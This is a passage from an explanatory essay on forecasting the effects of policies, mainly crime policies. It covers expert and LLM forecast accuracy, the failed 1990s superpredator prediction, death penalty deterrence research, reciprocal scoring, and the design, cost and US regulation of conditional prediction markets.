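Since 2020, researchers have been able to post a study on the Social Science Prediction Platform and collect forecasts before they publish the results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts, and had results for 66 of them. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was quite a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, and experts in the relevant field were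 no more accurate than other academics. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Some forecasters did well repeatedly across studies, which suggests that past accuracy is a better guide than credentials to who will forecast well.

In these studies, forecasters have tended to overestimate effects, and the average forecast has usually been more accurate than most individual forecasts. Forecasters have also been better at ranking effects than at estimating their size, but this finding has the weakest support because the results from the 14 nudges and the wallet study count against it.

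If forecasts are consistently too high, users can correct them. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Newsletters* recommend averaging forecasts from even a small group, shrinking the result towards realistic benchmarks, and giving more weight to forecasters with good records. Using the nudge figures, an official might multiply the next forecast by 1.4/4, or 0.35, so that a predicted gain of six points becomes 2.1. A conditional market's price gap could be corrected the same way, but someone would first have to run enough trials to estimate the multiplier.

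Forecasts in the wider literature have been less accurate. In a preliminary review of 104 papers, Evans and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between average forecasts and measured effects. DellaVigna and Pope's academics probably did better largely because they had a single task to think about and three results to start from. Evans and colleagues also found that many researchers collect forecasts after seeing their own results, and suspect that those who find no effect are especially keen to show that experts expected one. If so, the review exaggerates how optimistic experts are.

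Seven of the 104 papers also used prediction markets, which allows a rare comparison of markets with surveys. The contracts paid $1 if a repeat of a published experiment found a significant effect in the same direction. Traders received $50 to $100 to trade with, and an automated market maker of Hanson's type took the other side of every bet. Prices had a correlation of 0.54 with the outcomes, and average survey answers had one of 0.47. The mean price implied that 56% of the experiments would replicate and the surveys implied 55%, but only 42% did. Traders didn't bet against this excess optimism, though in principle they should have, since they had money at stake.

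Language models may make such forecasts nearly free. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. They were just as accurate for studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, so it was not simply recalling the answers. Like the human forecasters, it overestimated the sizes of the effects. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reported 78% accuracy at picking the right conclusion for trials outside the laboratory. GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer models would probably do better on both tasks. However, survey experiments measure what people answer minutes after reading a text, which is very different from how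 many burglaries happen the following year.

### Forecasts of crime-prevention trials

The clearest test of experts' predictions about crime comes from Liberia, where the experts were too pessimistic. Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years*, followed 999 men at high risk of committing crimes. A lottery had assigned each man to eight weeks of low-cost group therapy, $200 in cash, both, or neither. Earlier studies of such therapy had found benefits over one or two years, but nobody knew whether they would last.

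Blattman surveyed experts before the ten-year results came in. In remarks quoted in Gone Trending, Blattman recalled that almost all expected therapy alone or cash alone to have no effect after ten years. For the two together, a third predicted no effect and the rest predicted a steeply reduced one. Blattman was pessimistic too, but crime and violence were still down by about half among the men who had received both. Therapy alone also did better than the experts had expected. In the version published in 2023, Blattman and colleagues report that it reduced antisocial behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations, significantly more than after one year.

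An official who applied the usual correction for experts' tendency towards optimism, and shrank these forecasts by 0.35, would have made them less accurate. The experts were applying a sensible rule, that the effects of short programmes fade, to a case where it failed. This is only one trial, so it can't show that experts underrate crime prevention in general.

Beliefs about offenders can also shape which policies are tested. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports that redesigning New York City's summons form and sending text-message reminders to people accused of minor offences reduced missed court dates by 13% to 21%. In the researchers' surveys, most lay people saw a missed date as more deliberate than criminal justice professionals did, and this belief made them less willing to support reminders. Although these answers were not forecasts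 of how well the changes would work, a market open to the public would include many traders who hold this belief, and they would tend to price reminders too low.

### The juvenile crime wave that never came

Between the mid-1980s and 1993, the rate at which US police arrested juveniles for murder more than doubled. In 1995 the political scientist James Q. Wilson worked out what population growth would add. By the end of the decade there would be a million more teenagers aged 14 to 17, half of them boys. Six percent of the boys would become frequent offenders:

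1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 30,000

Wilson described these 30,000 as extra young "muggers, killers and thieves" and told readers to get ready. That November, John DiIulio, then at Princeton University, named the coming generation in a magazine article, *The Coming of the Super-Predators*. He later extended the calculation to 2010, predicting 4.5 million more boys and therefore 270,000 more superpredators than in 1990.

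The 6% came from a study of nearly 10,000 boys born in Philadelphia in 1945. About that share had at least five recorded contacts with the police, and they accounted for just over half of the group's offences. Most of those offences were not violent, so the 6% were frequent offenders, but few were killers. In 1996 the law professor Franklin Zimring pointed out another flaw, which was that DiIulio's 4.5 million included small children. And if 6% of all boys under 18 were superpredators, the country already had almost two million, so another 270,000 would be a fairly small increase.

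The teenage population grew as expected, but the predicted crime wave did not happen. By 2000 the juvenile arrest rate for murder had fallen by about three-quarters from its 1993 peak. It was already falling when DiIulio's article appeared, though the statistics were too recent to confirm a trend. In the meantime most states had made it easier to try juveniles as adults. DiIulio expressed regret in 2001, and in 2012 he joined other researchers in a Supreme Court brief that said the predictions had been wrong. James Alan Fox, a criminologist who had warned of a teenage "blood bath", also signed it.

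The forecasters had multiplied a projected population by a projected crime rate. Demographers can predict population well, but nobody could predict the crime rate, so the forecasters should have been less confident in the result. Nobody lost money on the forecast, and because it gave no probabilities, "30,000 more" cannot be scored the way a market price of 70% can.

Economists were not much better at explaining the fall in crime in the 1990s than criminologists had been at predicting it. *Understanding Why Crime Fell in the 1990s* (Levitt, 2004) credited more police, more prisoners, the decline of the crack epidemic and the legalisation of abortion two decades earlier. Other economists have disputed the abortion result ever since, and crime also fell in Canada, which had no comparable rise in imprisonment.

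### The murder surge of 2020

In 2020 the number of murders in the United States rose 29%, from about 16,700 to about 21,600. This was the largest one-year increase since national records began, and no prominent forecast had predicted a rise close to that size. By 2025 murders had fallen well below their level before the surge, and Wheeler's central forecast had missed a similar fall in violent crime.

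Researchers soon offered explanations for the rise in murder. Some blamed the pandemic, which closed schools and suspended the work of violence-prevention groups. Others noted that killings jumped in the weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, and argued that police had pulled back or that residents had stopped trusting them. A third group stressed record gun sales. Each explanation fits the rise, but the later fall is a better test, and the simplest version of each is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Other rich countries had the pandemic without a similar surge in murder. The guns bought in 2020 were still in circulation in 2025, when the murder rate was the lowest since 1956. Murder also fell in cities with very different approaches to policing.

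Any of these causes, or several together, may still have contributed. But a mayor in 2022 who wanted to know what would reduce murders could have found a qualified expert to support almost any answer, and a market price would only have combined those answers.

### Does the death penalty deter murder?

Economists have decades of data on the death penalty but still don't agree on how many murders it prevents, if any. In 1975 Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States prevented about eight murders. In 2003 Dezhbakhsh, Rubin and Shepherd used county data and put the figure at 18. Katz, Levitt and Shustorovich found little sign of any effect that same year.

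In *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate*, Donohue and Wolfers (2005) reran the main studies of how executions affect murder rates, making small, reasonable changes to the years covered, the states used for comparison, or the measure of political influence on executions. The estimates changed a great deal, and some switched sign, so that executions appeared to cause murders. They also compared the US homicide rate with Canada's. The two rose and fell together for decades, though Canada has executed nobody since 1962.

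Executions are too rare to settle whether they deter murder. Suppose each execution prevents five murders. At 32 executions a year, that would be 160 murders prevented, or about 1% of the 14,000 murders in states with the death penalty. The national number of murders changed by 29% in 2020 and by 18% in 2025. A researcher would have to detect a 1% effect amid changes of that size, and rule out every other difference between states with the death penalty, such as Texas, and states without it, such as Massachusetts.

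Manski and Pepper (2013), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, showed how little data it takes to produce a disagreement. No state could execute anyone in 1975, because the Supreme Court had halted executions, and by 1977 many states had the penalty again. These were the homicide rates per 100,000 people:

| | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States with the death penalty in 1977 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Other states | 8.0 | 6.9 |

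Comparing the two groups of states in 1977 suggests that the death penalty adds 2.8 homicides per 100,000 people. Comparing 1977 with 1975 in the states that brought it back suggests that it prevents 0.6. The rate fell by 0.5 more in the other states over those two years, which suggests that the penalty adds 0.5. The first estimate is correct if the two groups were otherwise alike, the second if nothing else changed over the two years, and the third if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The four homicide rates aren't enough to determine which assumption holds.

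In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the research on capital punishment and homicide. Manski and Wilson were both members. The committee concluded that the studies give no useful information about whether capital punishment lowers homicide, raises it or has no effect, and that nobody should use them to argue for or against capital punishment. It objected in particular that researchers had seldom accounted for the punishment murderers would otherwise face, such as life in prison without parole, and that they had assumed potential murderers know the risk of execution. Researchers could not agree on how to measure that risk. States had carried out only about 15% of the death sentences they had imposed since 1976.

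The committee was judging the evidence, and executions could still reduce or increase murders. Traders would have had the same studies as the committee, so a contract that implied 18 murders prevented per execution would mostly have reflected which studies they believed.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasts of the death penalty's effects can never be checked against a trial, as forecasts of nudges can. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) proposed a way to reward careful answers to such questions. Each person estimates the effect and is rewarded for coming close to the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The second group is rewarded in the same way, and the two groups cannot talk to each other.

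Suppose a forecaster thinks a moratorium would add 20 homicides a year. If the other group consists of able people who have studied the same evidence and are trying to be accurate, the forecaster's best guess about their median is also about 20. The best way to predict that median is therefore to think harder about the moratorium's effect. The sponsor never has to observe the outcome, and can ask directly about the causal effect and word the question to exclude anything the decision might reveal. The method therefore avoids the selection bias that comes with refunded bets.

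Karger and colleagues tested the method in two ways. First, they used questions whose answers would become known, and compared people rewarded for matching other forecasters with people rewarded for matching the truth. The two groups were about equally accurate. Then they asked skilled forecasters how many deaths various measures against COVID-19 would prevent. A government could have used the resulting estimates to weigh costs against benefits, but nobody knows how accurate they were. The evidence for the method's accuracy therefore comes from the first test, which shows that the reward motivates people to make an effort on questions where effort improves accuracy.

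Reciprocal scoring has a weakness when one person knows more than the rest. In the survey about government nudges, the median forecast was 4 points and the actual effect was 1.4. A member of a nudge unit who privately believed the effect was 1.95 would have scored best by answering 4, and the survey would have lost its most accurate forecast. An ordinary bet on the trials would have paid that person well. Forecasters could also settle on any answer that everyone finds easy to guess, such as zero or a famous published figure (18, for the death penalty).

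A sponsor could limit both problems by mixing in questions that a trial will soon resolve, without telling forecasters which ones. A forecaster who always copied the conventional answer would then lose money whenever a trial contradicted it. The sponsor could also choose the other group for its record on past trials, since DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters who were accurate in one study tended to be accurate in others. Neither step helps much if accuracy in predicting the effects of reminders and cash grants doesn't carry over to executions, and no one has found a way to test whether it does.

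## Could such markets be run, and would officials use them?

A conditional market needs an exchange, enough traders in every branch and a regulator's permission, whereas reciprocal scoring needs only two groups of forecasters. By late 2026, permission was no longer the main obstacle in the United States. Attracting traders is harder, because few people bet on economic outcomes a year or more away, and the prospect of a refund makes such bets even less attractive. A sponsor can pay people to trade, but officials may still ignore the result.

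### How much people trade

The Kalshi trades that Swanson and colleagues collected show how much money economic contracts attract. They covered 36 FOMC meetings and the releases of four economic statistics. The average amounts traded for each meeting or release were:

| Contract | Average traded |
|---|---|
| Policy rate | $356,000 |
| Monthly inflation | $69,000 |
| GDP growth | $46,000 |
| New jobs | $44,000 |
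| Unemployment rate | $18,000 |

A market on an FOMC decision would forecast inflation and unemployment, which attract much less money than the decision itself.

Trading also falls steeply with time to settlement. For the nearest policy-rate contract, doubling the months left cut trading by a factor of about 2.4. For inflation contracts after the nearest one, the estimates imply a factor of 3.5. If the inflation pattern continued for two years, a contract with 24 months left would trade about a ninetieth as much as one with two months left. This is a guess, because Kalshi usually lists contracts only a few months ahead. It once offered GDP contracts for later quarters, but dropped them in 2024 because so few people traded them.

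Prediction markets have grown a lot since then. Their total volume in 2025 was more than $25 billion, according to *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges. LexBlog reports that volume exceeded that amount in March 2026 alone. But sports reportedly account for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The growth shows that exchanges can handle the volume, but it doesn't show that many people want to bet on unemployment two years ahead.

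### Making a bet worth the trouble

The trader who must put up $500 to gain $5 on a homicide contract would also lose about $41 in interest, at 4% a year, if the money were locked up for two years. Paying interest on deposits would cover that loss, and one deposit could back bets in every branch, since only one branch's bets will count. A threshold like the one in the burglary contract would reduce the stake to $50 if the contract paid only for homicides above 450.

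Even with a smaller stake, the trader still risks a swing of about $22 for an expected gain of $5, because chance alone would typically move a count of 500 homicides by about 22.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little trading. If everyone is rational and trades only for profit, an offer to bet suggests that the person making it has better information, so nobody should accept. Henderson and colleagues reply that people have other motives. Some enjoy gambling. When markets in economic statistics opened in 2004, at least a few bank economists felt they had to trade to show confidence in their own forecasts. Traders on Google's internal market said they cared more about being named the best trader of the quarter than about the prizes. Such recognition might also motivate a criminologist, but it is less likely to attract a shopkeeper who knows which streets have become dangerous.

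### What a subsidy would cost

Hanson's automated market maker limits the cost of attracting traders. The sponsor sets the scale of the payments, *b*, and pays only for the difference between the opening forecast and the last one. If *n* outcomes all start at a probability of 1/*n*, the most the sponsor can lose is:

*b* ln[1 / (1/*n*)] = *b* ln *n*

For inflation divided into eight ranges, with *b* = 10,000, the sponsor can lose at most 10,000 × ln 8, or $20,794. Separate branches for a cut, a hold and a raise don't increase this limit, because the exchange refunds trades in the two branches that aren't chosen. Opening at a realistic forecast instead of equal probabilities lowers the sponsor's expected loss but raises the maximum loss. If the market opens with a 2% chance of very high inflation and it occurs, the sponsor could lose 10,000 × ln 50, or $39,120.

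What matters more is how much of this money rewards knowledge of the policy's effect. Suppose forecasts follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and one trader knows that the market's mean is wrong by *δ*. Correcting it earns, on average:

expected gain = *b* × *δ*² / (2*σ*²)

Suppose a sponsor spends heavily and sets *b* at $1 million, so that it could lose up to about $2.1 million on a market with eight ranges. On the FRB/US figures for a quarter-point rise, *δ* is at most 0.02 points of inflation and *σ* is about 0.9. A trader who knew this effect would expect to gain at most about $250 if prices did not reflect it. If that branch had a 40% chance of standing, the expected gain would fall to $100. Nearly all of the subsidy would go to people who were good at forecasting inflation generally.

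The same subsidy works much better for the imaginary city's hot-spot patrols, which prevent 200 burglaries. If other influences typically move the annual count by 630, the size of the national fall in 2025, knowing the patrols' effect would be worth about $50,000. Even with *b* at $10,000, that knowledge would be worth about $500. A city could therefore pay for useful research on patrols, but doing the same for a single quarter-point decision would be very expensive for a central bank.

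### The modest proposal

Henderson and colleagues ended their article with what they called a modest proposal for a trial. An organisation such as the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, would invite criminologists and police chiefs to bet on national crime figures for the next three years. The first 200 would each receive $200, which they could withdraw only after making trades worth $500 in total. The best trader would win an award with no cash value. At the same time, the organisers would collect forecasts made by other methods for comparison.

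The whole trial would have cost under $70,000, including $40,000 for the grants and less than $10,000 a year for software at the time. They knew of no earlier market in crime rates. Their trial would have tested only ordinary forecasts, because none of the contracts was conditional on a policy.

Feucht and Sabol, who worked at the National Institute of Justice and the Bureau of Justice Statistics, doubted that a national market would help anyone make a decision. Local governments spent $104 billion of the $204 billion that the country spent on criminal justice in 2005, and the federal government spent only $35 billion. Cleveland can't use a forecast of the national burglary rate to decide where to send its officers. Feucht and Sabol preferred to start with a local market, but noted that a city may have only a few experts and that its residents may all get their ideas about crime from the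 same newspapers and television stations.

They also saw a conflict in publishing traders' results. This would reward the best forecasters and show which methods work. But police chiefs who forecast badly might leave the market to avoid embarrassment, and better-informed traders would then have fewer people to win money from. Giving traders money to bet with might also be a problem, because they may bet it more carelessly than their own savings.

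Feucht and Sabol's hardest question was how to tell whether the trial had worked. If a market failed, supporters could blame its design and ask for another. They thought an answer would take several experiments in different places over several years, and advised any federal sponsor to decide beforehand when to stop. The rival forecasts that Henderson and colleagues wanted to collect offer a way to set that stopping rule. A sponsor could agree at the outset to run markets in 30 cities for three years, then close them unless their average error was smaller than that of a simple forecast, such as last year's figure.

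### What US law allows

Since 2000, federally regulated exchanges have been able to list new contracts by certifying that the contracts comply with the law, without asking for approval first. In 2010 Congress let the CFTC block contracts on events that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's 2011 rule went further and, as written, banned all contracts on such events.

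This mostly doesn't apply to contracts on interest rates and inflation. The law exempts changes in certain financial measures, but it identifies them by citing a subsection that doesn't exist. The CFTC treats the citation as a drafting error and reads it as referring to the subsection that lists interest rates, inflation and other macroeconomic measures.

Crime contracts are more exposed to a regulatory ban than monetary ones. In 2023 the CFTC blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, arguing that betting on elections was gaming and was illegal in many states. A federal court overturned the order in 2024, ruling that the CFTC had to consider the event being bet on rather than the act of betting, and that elections are neither games nor crimes. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025. The court's reasoning helps election markets but not a market on murder, because murder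 is a crime.

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed to replace the blanket ban with case-by-case decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency said it would probably reject contracts on illegal activity unless they concerned crime rates in a general area over an extended period. A contract on a city's burglaries in 2028 seems to fit that exception, but one on a single block's burglaries next week does not.

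The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, and anyone planning a crime market should check that the final text keeps the exception. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the CFTC must begin any review within ten days of listing and has until day 90 to issue an order. If it issues none, the contract can stay on the exchange. The factors it will consider include whether a contract is useful for hedging or price discovery, how easily someone could manipulate it, and whether insiders could exploit it. A legislature can pass a bill in less than 90 days, so an exchange would have to list a contract on a crime bill before anyone knew the bill's final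 wording.

State governments are the other legal risk. Many treat sports contracts as gambling and are fighting the exchanges in court. The CFTC has sued some states, arguing that only it can regulate these markets. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the agency wants to write this position into its rules. These disputes are mainly about sports, but a ruling that event contracts in general fall under state gambling law would also affect crime markets.

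When the law was much less settled, Bell (2010) proposed two ways to protect a crime market from state gambling laws. A federal agency could sponsor it, since federal law would then probably override those laws, or the market could rely on the constitutional right to free speech. Protecting people from crime is one of government's main duties, so the market's price is a public judgement on officials, who may want to suppress it. Bell argued that if the Constitution protects spending on political campaigns, it should protect these bets even more, since they don't ask anyone to vote a particular way. A state could answer that it is restricting only the bet and that residents can still publish any forecast they like. The free-speech argument is less needed if federal regulators allow crime-rate contracts.

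Bell was also sceptical of the legal precautions in the modest proposal. Henderson and colleagues hoped that a market would not count as gambling if traders could win but not lose. But if traders can take their $200 and leave, they may never trade. If they have to trade first, a disappointed trader could claim that their time and effort counted as payment, which would make the market look like gambling again.

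### Officials and police officers as traders

Henderson and colleagues would let almost anyone trade, because if the organisers already knew who had the best information, they could simply interview those people. Their clearest exception is the staff who compile the FBI's crime figures. If those staff could trade, others would suspect that anyone who offered them a bet had already seen the figures, and trading might stop.

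Patrol officers are a harder case. They know a lot about local crime, but an officer who has bet on a rise in burglary has a reason to be less diligent, and trading could distract from police work. Henderson and colleagues suggest that police chiefs could trade on what their officers tell them. That would be unwise in a market on patrols, because the chief also chooses the patrol plan. As a compromise for companies, Hanson has proposed letting well-informed insiders trade only if they announce their trades in advance. A simpler rule for a police department would let officers trade for recognition instead of money, and exclude the chief and the analysts who produce the crime count.

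Central bankers are unlikely to trade in these markets. In 2021 two regional Fed presidents stepped down after their personal trading became public, and the FOMC has since barred senior officials from trading derivatives. The CFTC considers event contracts derivatives. The practical alternative is for the Fed to publish its staff forecast before each meeting.

Regulators are also paying more attention to insiders. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets in February 2026, after an exchange closed two cases of alleged trading on confidential information. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges must also collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. This data should make it easier to catch a Fed employee who bets on a rate decision, but collecting it weakens the case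 for crime markets, which relies partly on anonymous trading. Henderson and colleagues never fully resolved this conflict. They wanted criminals to trade, but also suggested that police treat unusually large profits as a sign of criminal activity.

### Betting on murder

Many people think it is wrong to profit from a killing, even if the law allows it. *Predicting Crime* compares such bets to life insurance, which also pays out on a death. But the law generally bars strangers from insuring someone's life, to prevent people from gaining from the deaths of those they have no stake in. A better defence is that the contract depends on the total number of killings in a whole city, so no trader profits noticeably from any one death.

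*Morality and Markets*, a comment that supports the proposal's aims, describes two other likely objections. The first is that criminals could trade. Henderson and colleagues answer that prosecutors already reduce sentences in return for testimony, and police already reward informants. The second is that the death penalty is too serious to leave to a market. This is a strong objection to futarchy, in which prices would determine the decision, but a weaker one to a market used only to advise a governor. A price can't settle the moral disagreement over executions, because people who oppose them on principle would do so even if traders expected executions to save lives.

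The Policy Analysis Market shows how quickly such objections can end a project. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the project, and Hanson helped design it. Traders would have bet on political and military events in the Middle East and on combinations of events, including how the region might respond to American policy. On July 28, 2003, two senators denounced it as a market for betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. The project's website had used the assassination of Yasser Arafat as a sample contract. According to Hanson, whose later account Henderson and colleagues cite, much of the opposition was to markets that the researchers had never proposed.

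The new CFTC rule keeps the same boundary. The agency expects to reject nearly all contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. A crime market would be politically safer if it used play money and prizes and started with contracts on burglary or car theft instead of murder.

### Would officials act on the answer?

Officials may not want a public forecast. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a mayor would find it hard to justify paying for forecasts instead of another police officer. A price that implied rising crime in one neighbourhood could scare off developers and new residents, and would make the city's current policy look like a failure. Police unions might resist changes that the prices supported.

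Officials who are willing to follow a market's forecast still take a risk. If burglaries rise after a police chief follows a consultant's advice, the chief can name the consultant and explain the reasoning, but a chief who followed a market would have to defend a number produced by unknown traders for unknown reasons. Feucht and Sabol considered this the main gap in the proposal, because officials may not act on a forecast even if it is accurate. They did agree that public prices have one advantage over private advice, since residents could see when officials had ignored a warning that proved correct.

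In 2010, Feucht and Sabol found few existing prediction markets whose forecasts had informed decisions. Most of the exceptions were in companies, which kept the details private. Governments have since used forecasting platforms more often, but mainly for ordinary forecasts. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for staff with security clearances from 2010 to 2020, and the British government opened a similar forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Virginia's health department worked with the forecasting site Metaculus during the COVID-19 pandemic. Little is public about which decisions, if any, these forecasts changed.

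Central banks are the most regular users of market forecasts, and the Fed published the study of Kalshi by Diercks and colleagues in its research series. But the prices they use don't let them compare one decision with another.

Henderson and colleagues expected markets to gain influence only by building a record of useful forecasts. A conditional market's record covers only the policies that officials adopt, so the best place to start would be a city already running randomised trials. There, a police chief could also check the gaps between the conditional prices against the trial results.
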